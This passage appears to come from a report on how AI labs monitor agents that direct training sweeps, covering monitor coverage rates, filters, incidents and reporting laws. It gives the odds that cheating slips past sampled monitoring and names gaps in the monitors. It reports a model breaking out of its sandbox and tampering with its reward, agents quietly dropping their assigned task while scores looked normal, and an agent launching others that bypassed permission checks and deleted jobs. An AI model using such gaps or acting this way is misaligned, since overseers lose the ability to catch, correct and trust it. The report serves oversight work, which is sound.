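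In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. In April, it froze its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors. But in some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Runs in a sweep often share environments, so one wrong dismissal could affect every run.

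Such mistakes can affect a model's behaviour as well as a run's score. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved less before this training.

#### What the August Risk Report covers

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August describes the company's offline monitoring in more detail, but only as it stood on 15 July, before most of these changes. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

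The amount of monitoring depended heavily on how an employee ran an agent. The rates below come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, and apply to most internal users:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | All | Output only |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Output only |
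| Potentially impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | 25% | Input and output |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Input and output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Input and output |

A 0.2% sample can be more useful than it looks. If Anthropic samples individual calls to the model, as the wording suggests, a single call may reveal much of a run, because an agent's input normally includes the conversation so far. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and copies the test answers at the 50th. The chance that the monitor reads at least one of the 51 calls from the 50th onward is 1 − 0.998<sup>51</sup>, or about 10%. If ten agents in the sweep do the same, the chance that it reads at least one such call from any of them rises to about 64%. If all ten copy the answers only in their last call, the chance is about 2%.

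The monitor then has to recognise the cheating, and the alert has to pass a second filter before a person sees it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alerts. Mowshowitz is more concerned about losing genuine alerts predictably than at random. In a sweep, the losses could well be predictable, because the filter might make the same mistake on hundreds of similar runs.

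Staff read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. If one sweep produced 300 genuine alerts, reading them all would take six weeks and leave no time for anything else. A summarising tool picks out the most concerning cases, so staff should see a break-in quickly, but a copied answer key might wait.

The monitors check for deception of the user, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. Anthropic's list does not include ordinary reward hacking separately, but an agent that passed off a hacked score as a real result would be deceiving its user.

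Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Its models did not mention these when asked to guess the most important weaknesses. A METR employee who attacked the system for three weeks in February and March found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring, then realised that it also means the known weaknesses are worse.

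#### Three days before anyone opened the notebook

The Risk Report also describes an experiment that closely resembles an agent-directed sweep. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. Software scored each dataset, and the researchers mostly followed the scores and summaries.

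One agent grew uneasy about creating data that could get past safety monitoring. It decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the reason in the notebook.

At the average pace of Li's dashcam sweep, about 1,160 runs would finish in three days. These agents were also easy to catch, because they had written down what they were doing in a place where people could read it.

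Mowshowitz doubts that the agents were misaligned. Anthropic had asked them to invent ways of corrupting a model, so some reluctance seems reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks an agent that objects to a task should be free to refuse openly, and that the three-day delay was probably a failure of process. The delay matters for overseeing a sweep whatever the agents' motives were, because the researchers believed the agents were still looking for new methods after they had stopped.

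#### Agents outside the monitoring

In another incident, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with a setting that skips permission checks. Anthropic was not monitoring those agents either, and people found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

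Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. When it published the Risk Report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use on such clusters.

An agent directing a sweep could easily make the same mistake, since its work includes stopping weak runs and clearing up old jobs. Another team would probably complain if the agent deleted their runs, but possibly nobody would notice if it deleted the evidence of its own failed runs.

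A monitor can also stop working without anyone realising. For about eleven months, a setting turned off Anthropic's usual filters for biological risks in conversations with outside contractors, along with the log of what the filters would have caught. The gap affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but discovering the gap made it think similar problems were more likely, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

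A team can find such a failure sooner by regularly feeding the monitor a known violation and checking that it raises an alert, as *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends. In a sweep, the team could add one run with a planted hack at the start. OpenAI plans to probe its own security controls automatically.

Anthropic's monitors also rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which training may have made less reliable. For several recent models, Anthropic mistakenly let that reasoning affect the reward in 0.2% to 5.1% of training episodes. The rate was highest for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes the mistake made that model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Anthropic has more than once thought it had removed nearly all such errors, then found others.

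Anthropic's longer-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. This would make a sweep hard to run unnoticed, but the Risk Report lists the goal as not yet complete.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, do not appear to have published a comparable account. Google has published useful results on how training can make a model's reasoning less informative, but has not published what share of its internal runs it monitors or how soon someone must stop a bad one. Alibaba researchers disclosed the cryptocurrency mining but did not describe a standing system for reading transcripts.

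According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. An outsider can't tell from that statement who would respond to an alert overnight, though it may describe how the company divides the work.

Some of these companies may have good monitoring that they have not described. Google and Meta, at least, have let outsiders examine some of their internal practices.

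### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR ran its first assessment of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls it a pilot and states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. The main finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

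A sweep could make a rogue deployment harder to spot, because a few extra jobs would barely stand out among thousands. This is an inference from how sweeps work, not one of METR's findings. METR's assessment also predates the summer's incidents and the changes that followed, so it can't show whether the new monitoring works.

Outside assessors have since gained more regular access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

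The agreed scope of an assessment could matter more than the right to publish, as OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation showed. An assessor allowed to request any transcript could pick a random sweep and check how many of its runs a monitor had read. Neither company has announced such a check.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust has not yet requested one, including for the August report.

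### Whether the law requires a report

No US state requires a developer to report every anomaly in an internal experiment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury
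- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

The last item doesn't require anyone to get hurt, so it is the most likely to apply to an internal experiment. But it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

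A run that trains on the test answers would not normally meet this definition. Neither would an agent that quietly mines cryptocurrency, unless it deceived its developer in a way that showed a much more serious danger. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the Hugging Face attack. Some agents there created false records, but the developer would have to decide whether that subverted its monitoring and demonstrated enough extra risk.

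SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A serious problem in a sweep could appear in such a summary, but the law doesn't require a list of incidents or the share of runs that a developer monitors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It builds on California's law, so whether an internal anomaly must be reported will probably depend on similar questions. The shorter deadline makes little difference if nobody notices the incident for months, as happened with Anthropic's January break-in.

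Illinois goes further on audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. If a developer's safety framework promises to monitor training runs that use tools, an auditor might ask for proof, but the audit may not cover sweeps at all if the framework doesn't mention such runs.

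### Four sweeps

The table applies these practices to four sweeps at a laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic. The detection times are estimates based on published rules and past cases, since neither company has published such times for sweeps.

| Sweep | Likely signal | Who would see it | How soon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, no agent | An odd score or chart | The team running it | Hours to weeks | Good, from published sweeps |
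| Reinforcement learning of a frontier model with tools | A transcript alert or blocked action | On-call safety, security and research staff | About an hour if severe, otherwise unclear | Mostly company statements and tests on known incidents |
| Agent-directed, in the standard coding system | A transcript alert | Staff who review flagged transcripts | Under an hour to several days | A few real cases, with mixed results |
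| Agent-directed, in a custom setup, a small model's project or a vendor's cluster | A security alarm or visible damage | Whoever runs the machines | Minutes to months | Strong evidence of gaps, little on how often they matter |

In sweeps of ordinary networks, no agent is at work, so there are no transcripts for the new monitoring to cover, and none are needed. The remaining risk is a bug that spoils the results. None of the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August would have found the silent misconfigurations in Li's sweep sooner.

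The sweep of reinforcement learning with tools should get the closest attention. If one of its 18 runs trains a model that starts scanning the company's network, a monitor at OpenAI should flag the transcript and page someone, who should then pause the run. At Anthropic, the classifier should block the scan if it covers that environment. Network alarms give both companies a second chance to catch the scan.

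Cheating inside the sandbox is less likely to get a run stopped quickly. OpenAI's monitors look for it, but the company's rules allow some problems to be fixed after the run. Anthropic rolled back three days of training, which suggests that staff can catch a new behavior within days but doesn't show how many others they missed.

Suppose an agent in a standard coding system, such as Codex or Claude Code, directs a sweep overnight and edits the script that computes the score. The lab's monitor can read the edit and the agent's reasoning. METR estimated in July that nearly all Codex traffic inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring. Anthropic's output monitor read everything with extended reasoning from the company's most common agent scaffolds.

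The training jobs that the agent launches are ordinary programs and leave no transcript of their own. If the agent writes "load the validation set" but its script opens the test set, the monitor has to detect the mismatch from the code. It also has to read the conversation before the sweep ends, which OpenAI's March system did not do.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. A model found the cheating by Anthropic's automated researchers, but only after the experiments were over. In the notebook case, a person eventually noticed the slow progress. We can't tell whether a monitor read those agents' transcripts and missed the problem, or never read them.

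The same agent could also run outside the standard system, from a researcher's own script. METR estimated lower coverage for agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its Responses API. OpenAI's August rule should now cover an Astra agent wherever it uses tools, if the company enforces the rule in custom setups. At Anthropic, a custom agent could fall into the traffic that the fuller monitor sampled at 0.2%. The August expansion should have raised that rate, but Anthropic did not publish a new one.

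The rules for a powerful agent still apply when it is tuning a small network. If the small model is itself the agent, it may fall below OpenAI's threshold, and the team may then have to arrange its own monitoring.

A vendor sees the network alarms and job log on its own cluster, while the developer may see only the calls to its model. Each could assume the other is watching. Anthropic asks partners to monitor cyber tests of its unreleased models in real time and to end any run that goes out of bounds, but this commitment does not cover a contractor's ordinary tuning sweep.

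People noticed the agent that deleted jobs at Anthropic because the damage was obvious. If it had trained on the test answers instead, the person most likely to notice would have been a researcher trying to repeat the winning run. Teams can avoid some of this risk by launching the directing agent through the company's standard coding system, even if the training jobs run elsewhere. The monitor would then at least have the agent's instructions, reasoning and code.
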